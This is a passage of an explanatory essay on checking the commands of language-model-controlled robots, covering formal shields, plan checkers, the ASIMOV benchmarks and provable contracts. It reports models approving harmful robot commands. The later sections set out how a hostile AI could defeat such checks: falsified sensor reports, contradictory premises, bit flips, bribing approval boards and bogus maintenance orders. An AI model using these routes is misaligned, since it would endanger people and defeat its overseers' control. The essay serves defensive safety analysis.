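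Before the robot starts, a program computes a shield from the rules. It treats the task as a game in which the surroundings choose the sensor readings and the shield chooses the command. The shield wins if it can always issue a command that follows the rules, whatever the readings and whatever the language model proposed. Every field has finitely many values, so the program can decide whether a winning shield exists. While the robot walks, the shield only has to look up the current situation in a table and, if necessary, calculate a replacement command. On slippery ground, it might replace a gallop with a slower trot.

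Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated 480 runs of 20 seconds each. Without the shield, they counted 495 violations when a person gave the instructions and 560 when a language model planned. With the shield, they counted none. The proof predicts this, since the simulator supplies exactly the readings that the rules refer to. The shield took about 0.1 ms of the 20 ms available for each command. They report that the language model took 3.6 ms on average, which is surprisingly fast for a model its size.

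The shield slowed the robot. When the researchers gave the robot instructions unrelated to walking, such as "show us how nervous you are", its average speed level was 11.0 without the shield and 7.1 with it.

The device can check only half of this rule locally, because it can read the speed from the command but needs a sensor to detect the terrain. A worst-case check could work without the sensor by limiting the speed to level 3 everywhere, but this would also slow the robot on dry concrete.

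The terrain field can be flat, rocky, slippery or soft. A rock covered in wet moss is both rocky and slippery, and if the sensor reports "rocky", this rule permits level 15. The proof also doesn't show that level 3 is slow enough to prevent a fall. Some of the specifications rely on assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the slope reading changes by at most two levels between steps. A kerb could violate that assumption. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot, and they list sensor noise and the coarse levels among the remaining problems.

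### From "goto" to the motors

Even if the rule and the symbols are correct, checking the plan does not verify the path the robot takes. Suppose a formula forbids "goto(region 3)" because a child is playing there, and the plan consists of the single step "goto(region 2)". The automaton accepts the plan because it contains no forbidden symbol, but the robot will still drive past the child if the navigation software takes a shortcut through region 3.

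Zhan and colleagues checked plans and simulated movements separately for safety problems. For the movements, they ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree that branches wherever the runs differ. A program then tested whether the rules held on every branch. Some dangers appeared only in the simulated movements, such as a phone getting wet or a lit candle being too close to paper.

| Model | Formulas equivalent to the rule | Plans that kept the rules | Simulated runs that kept the rules |
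|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of these four models at translating rules and writing safe plans, but about two-thirds of its simulated runs broke a rule. GPT-5.5 was the weakest at both tasks but the safest in the simulated runs. How well a model translates rules and writes safe plans is therefore a poor guide to how safely the robot moves.

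Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop between plans and runs to details such as the coordinates that the models chose, and to controllers without safety mechanisms. The comparison is imperfect because they tested the plans on 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, but tested the movements in AI2-THOR on a larger set that also included short tasks. They also state that their method finds violations but does not prove their absence, since a few runs can miss a rare one.

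Temporal logic of this kind cannot express quantities such as braking distance. Ravichandran and colleagues concede that it may be unsuitable where a robot's dynamics are critical to safety. Zhan and colleagues left out rules with time limits because the simulators don't keep time accurately enough, and they suggest a different logic for limits on speed and force. A drive's speed limit or a filter that keeps the arm out of a region can cover part of this gap, since both act on the movement regardless of which symbol produced it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar division in Google's robot models, where the model reasons about what is safe to do and separate low-level systems handle matters such as collision avoidance.

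### How well models recognise danger

RoboGuard and RoboSafe rely on a language model to identify a danger before software can check for it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure this ability. The first version consisted of questions about whether a situation or action was safe and, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), scored how often models' answers matched human judgements. That report describes Google's own models as having a strong understanding of physical safety. However, some of them had received additional training on questions of the same kind, so the result is weaker evidence that they would recognise dangers unlike those in the test.

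The second version, which *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced, is based on real injury reports and adds videos, most of the material being generated by AI. It also tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises the results as three gaps:

- Models understood danger better in text than in video.
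- No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body.
- Small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in a data centre.

The second gap may be the easiest to close without a better model. A model has to estimate from a picture whether a box weighs more than 20 kg, but an arm with torque sensors can measure the weight as soon as it starts to lift, and a local check can stop the lift if the box is too heavy.

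*ARC* reports that Google added a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It argues that such tests show how a model behaves under test conditions but do not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, similarly argues that multiple-choice text tests can't reproduce the way a robot's own action can immediately change the danger.

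In 2025, researchers at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University tested language models on commands for robots in kitchens, offices and homes for older people. Every model failed, according to Carnegie Mellon's account of the study (Lindahl, 2025). The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. The researchers concluded that a language model should not be the only system controlling a physical robot, and called for independent safety certification.

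Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the kind of danger. In the RoboGuard tests, the planner carried out 1.3% of the harmful instructions when the researchers stated them openly. The robots in the RoboSafe tests used the same model, GPT-4o, and without a guardrail they carried out 84.1% of the dangerous household tasks. The RoboGuard instructions included setting off a bomb and knocking a shelf onto somebody, which sound more violent than a household danger such as putting a fork into a microwave. The two teams also used different planning software, so the kind of danger may not explain the whole difference.

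A newer model also overlooked most dangers when judging a robot's actions. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly passed 95% of the safe runs but failed on nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by objecting to the wrong part. When the planner tried again using this model's criticism, the share of safe runs rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 points when it used violations found by the formal checker. In one task, the robot had to heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal spoon. The judging model missed the spoon in all three rounds, while the robot with the formal checker removed it in the second. The checker had the advantage of an existing rule about metal and a simulator that reported where the spoon was.

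A general rule such as "do not harm anyone" doesn't provide that advantage. If a language model doesn't classify taking away somebody's cane as harmful, it won't derive a formula that forbids it, and the automaton will accept the plan. A designer who anticipates this case can add a rule that the robot must never carry a mobility aid away from its user. The map then has to show which cane belongs to whom, and whether its owner has just asked the robot to put it in the cupboard.

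## How much would local checks protect against a capable AI that controls machines?

A language model might overlook a metal spoon in a microwave by mistake, but an AI system that set out to hurt people would search for dangerous commands that the checks permit. A very capable one might find some that no engineer had thought of. Some researchers hope that mathematical proofs can protect people even from such a system, because a device can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

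### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want dangerous devices to obey provable contracts, which are formal rules enforced by secure hardware. The AI system proposes an action together with a proof that the action follows the rules, and the hardware carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* describes such a contract as a gatekeeper between the AI system and the machines, software or networks it acts on.

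The central argument is that even a superhuman AI system can't prove a falsehood, so people could use its designs and commands without knowing what it wants. The AI system may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. People control the specification, with help from AI. Further contracts restrict how anyone may change the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply local checks to the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all three checks.

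Omohundro thinks liability law can't protect people from a capable AI system, because the system could hide where it came from and leave its victims with nobody to sue. He also distrusts human approval of individual actions, because people think too slowly to supervise such a system and it could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. He would rather people write the rules in advance.

### Which of these contracts are local

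Some of the rules that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest need only a device's own data, while others need facts that the device may have no way to get:

| Proposed rule | What the device has to establish | Is the rule local? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI program stops running after an expiry date. | the date | Yes, given a reliable clock |
| A chip runs only while it receives fresh digital tokens. | that the tokens are valid | Yes, if only the regulator can issue them |
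| Hardware works only in a permitted area. | its position | Yes, if nobody has faked the position signal |
| A program gets only the access that its legitimate purpose requires. | the purpose | No |
| A drone flies only with a proof of safety. | what is in its way and what its cargo is for | No |
| Design software produces only molecules that are safe for people. | what the molecule does in a body | No |

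The three local rules restrict when and where hardware runs. With the token rule, a regulator could shut down a chip by withholding tokens, however clever the program on it. Until the regulator did so, the rule would not restrict which commands the program could send to a robot arm.

Tegmark and Omohundro think work on proofs can go ahead before anyone can define "don't harm humans". They expect large gains from rules that are easy to state, especially in computer security. Omohundro has since said that coarse rules, such as that robots, cars and planes shouldn't crash into things or harm people, would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. But some coarse rules, such as "don't crash into things", can't be checked locally.

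### What a hostile AI can do with a valid proof

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, so an AI system that can't prove a falsehood from true premises may still be able to make a premise false. Suppose an AI system controls a robot arm and also reports what the gripper is holding. If the arm picks up a 30 cm rod and the system reports an empty gripper, it can correctly prove that the modelled arm stays out of a keep-out zone, even though the rod sweeps through the zone. The AI system must therefore have no control over the device model or the sensor readings.

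Contradictory premises are worse. Suppose a device model gives the tool's length as 200 mm in one place and 250 mm in another. Then 200 = 250, so 0 = 50, and dividing by 50 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any speed shows that the speed is zero. The AI system can now prove that a tool moving at 5 m/s obeys a limit of 250 mm/s, and the proof checker will accept the proof. Engineers who test the device with ordinary commands may never notice the contradiction, but a capable theorem prover could find it. Engineers can rule out contradictions by finding one set of values that satisfies all the premises.

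Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, a powerful AI system may find a way to violate it. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, any statement that is true in every case the premises allow has a proof, so a property without one must fail in some case they allow. But that case may never occur. For example, a robot arm's own data can't rule out a hand in the path of its knife, but an AI system can't exploit that gap if the room is locked and empty. A missing proof can therefore mean that the command is dangerous or just that the premises omit a relevant fact.

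Attackers can also exploit physical effects that a proof ignores. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps its contents, but in some memory chips, repeatedly reading certain locations can flip bits that the program never wrote to. Omohundro would require AI systems to prove that their code avoids such access patterns, but this only works for the patterns engineers know about.

A rare flaw in a check also matters more when an AI system is looking for it. Suppose a check wrongly permits one command in ten million. A controller that sends 100 random commands per second would take about 28 hours on average to send that command, but an AI system that has worked out which command it is can send it first.

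### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

Critics have concentrated on the DNA example. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics argue that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure them all to set the simulation's starting state.

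Omohundro agreed that no program can currently tell whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. He concluded that a synthesiser should refuse uncertain cases, since whoever builds the system has to show that it is safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the machine would make only those. He pointed out that anyone can currently buy a synthesiser without such controls for a few thousand dollars.

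He also said that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test for which sequences are safe. Their 2023 paper can easily be read as proposing one, since it describes design software that would reject anything not "provably safe for humans".

In this version, the machine verifies only that the board signed the sequence, and it can do this locally, just as a drone can check a signed approval. The rule would still help a great deal, because an AI system that had invented a new pathogen couldn't get a protected machine to make it. But it would also delay legitimate research, since a laboratory with a new vaccine design would have to wait for a signature too.

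The theorem doesn't cover the board's judgement. If the board wrongly approves one sequence in 10,000, a list of a million approved sequences will contain about 100 dangerous ones. An AI system might also deceive or bribe the board's members, which is Omohundro's own objection to human approval. Reviewing sequences in advance still depends on people, as does having an operator approve each action as it happens, but a board has more time than the operator, and the machine could require several signatures.

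Critics also ask how a user can know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might contain a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it gives an attacker access. They suggest sensors that detect tampering and then delete the machine's cryptographic keys, but concede that attackers could trigger these sensors on purpose to disable machines. The critics expect that guaranteeing a match between the machine and the proof would require continual physical inspection.

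### Where the difficulty moves

Hatfield-Dodds extends his objection to the whole approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. He argues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, and he wants formal verification to be one method among several.

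Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, and the objection is weakest for local properties. With a speed limit, for example, a question about a neural network that nobody understands becomes a few questions about a gear ratio and an encoder, which a technician can test in an afternoon. Checking whether DNA is harmless is different, because moving the problem only replaces one question that nobody can answer with another.

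The critics give the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of the same contrast. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software wouldn't fail because of certain errors in the code, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. The critics add that, despite years of investment, nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash.

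Defenders have answered with narrower claims. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* presents cars as a near-term use for proofs and explicitly doesn't argue that the approach solves AI safety in general. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, proposes a small monitor that keeps a car safe as it drives. People then have to trust far less than all of the car's software, but they still have to trust the sensor hardware, along with the monitor, the low-level control and the actuators.

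Omohundro also argues that a proof about a physical system doesn't require simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy never increases unless something pushes it. If the spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and the system starts with 1 J, the weight can't move more than √(2 × 1 / 200) = 0.1 m from its resting position, however long it swings. An energy tank in a robot arm relies on similar reasoning. But a bound on energy wouldn't show whether a virus is dangerous, and nobody has found a comparably simple law that would.

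### Can a specification capture harm completely?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that no specification can. Let $O$ be the truth about whether a command does harm, and let $V$ be the specification's verdict. (Young uses a different letter and describes $V$ simply as the specification, but a fixed text has nothing random about it, so the verdict on a randomly chosen command is the natural reading.) The entropy $H(O)$ measures in bits how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information $I(O;V)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. According to Young, whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context,

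$$I(O;V)<H(O).$$

The paper gives no full proof. It derives the result from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from, and from the premise that harm is something external to the specification. The theorem by itself shows only that $I(O;V)$ can't be larger than $H(O)$. By definition,

$$I(O;V)=H(O)-H(O\mid V),$$

where $H(O\mid V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. The inequality is therefore strict exactly when some uncertainty remains.

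Uncertainty about $O$ before the check isn't enough to make the inequality strict. Suppose $O$ is whether a command drives the tool faster than 250 mm/s, and half of all commands do. Then $H(O)$ is 1 bit, and an exact calculation from the joint speeds removes all of it, so the two sides are equal. The inequality is strict only if the verdict lacks something that the answer depends on. That premise is plausible for harm, as the knife on the table shows, but it doesn't follow from information theory.

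Young suggests the ratio $I(O;V)/H(O)$ as a measure of how well a specification matches what people mean by harm. This ratio can be misleading as a measure of safety. Suppose a hand lies in the knife's path in one room out of ten:

- A check with a camera that misses one hand in 100, and never raises a false alarm, has a ratio of about 0.98. It lets the knife cut somebody in one of every 1,000 attempted sweeps.
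- A check that refuses every sweep has a ratio of 0, because its verdict is always the same. Its knife never cuts anyone.

An incomplete specification can therefore be safe if it permits only harmless commands, even if it blocks many other harmless ones. A worst-case check works this way. This approach fails where blocking a command can also do harm, as with commands to an aircraft's brakes or a clamp on a blood vessel.

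Young also reports a proof that deciding whether a set of rules has a consistent interpretation is NP-complete, even in a simplified form. If 30 words in the rules have two possible meanings each, there are about a billion combinations, and no known method is fast for every such problem. A consistent reading is quick to check once found, though the check wouldn't show that it is the reading people meant. Provable contracts also rely on answers being easier to check than to find.

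### What limits on force and reach leave to a hostile controller

Because of these doubts about specifications, Young proposes hardware that limits an AI system's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. A circuit breaker works this way because it reacts to the current, and persuasion can't stop it. The proposal is still a research plan without experiments.

Many existing limits, such as a motor drive's speed limit, depend on settings that an AI system might change. A metal end stop and a motor too weak to move the arm fast impose limits without settings, but these limits are harder to adjust for the next job.

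Suppose a hostile AI system controls an arm that is bolted to the floor, reaches 0.8 m and can't move its tool faster than 250 mm/s. The arm can't touch someone standing 2 m away, and it can hardly throw anything at them either. An object released at a height of 1 m falls for 0.45 s, so at 250 mm/s it lands about 11 cm away, compared with 2.3 m at 5 m/s. Someone within reach has time to step back, because the tool takes 3.2 s to cover 0.8 m, unless they are unable to move, like a patient under anaesthetic.

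A force limit prevents crushing blows, but a sharp blade can cut skin with about 15 N. A robot arm can also release energy it doesn't supply. If it pushes a 3 kg bottle off a 1 m shelf with 10 N over 5 cm, it does 0.5 J of work, but the bottle hits the floor with about 29 J. Pressing another machine's start button can release far more energy.

Limiting each arm's reach doesn't limit how far a group of arms can pass an object. Ten arms in a row, each with a reach of 0.8 m, can pass a knife about 16 m across a factory without any of them leaving its permitted space. Preventing this requires a rule for the whole row, which supports Leveson's view that safety is a property of the system.

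Young leaves open whether hardware limits can reduce the uncertainty that software has to resolve. They clearly can in some cases. If a soft gripper is too weak to hurt a hand, its software doesn't need to tell hands from paper bags before closing it. But once the gripper picks up a scalpel, it can injure a hand, so the software has to tell the two apart again.

These limits apply only to machines that have them. If 99% of 10,000 synthesisers required a signature, an attacker could still use the other 100. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards, and Omohundro has acknowledged that an AI system could hide outside the protected infrastructure. He thinks the most dangerous years are those before this infrastructure is complete.

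A hostile AI system may not need to command a machine. It could send a technician a plausible maintenance order to remove an arm's end stop or fit a stronger motor. The arm's local check would receive no command to refuse, and after the work the check's model of the arm would be wrong.
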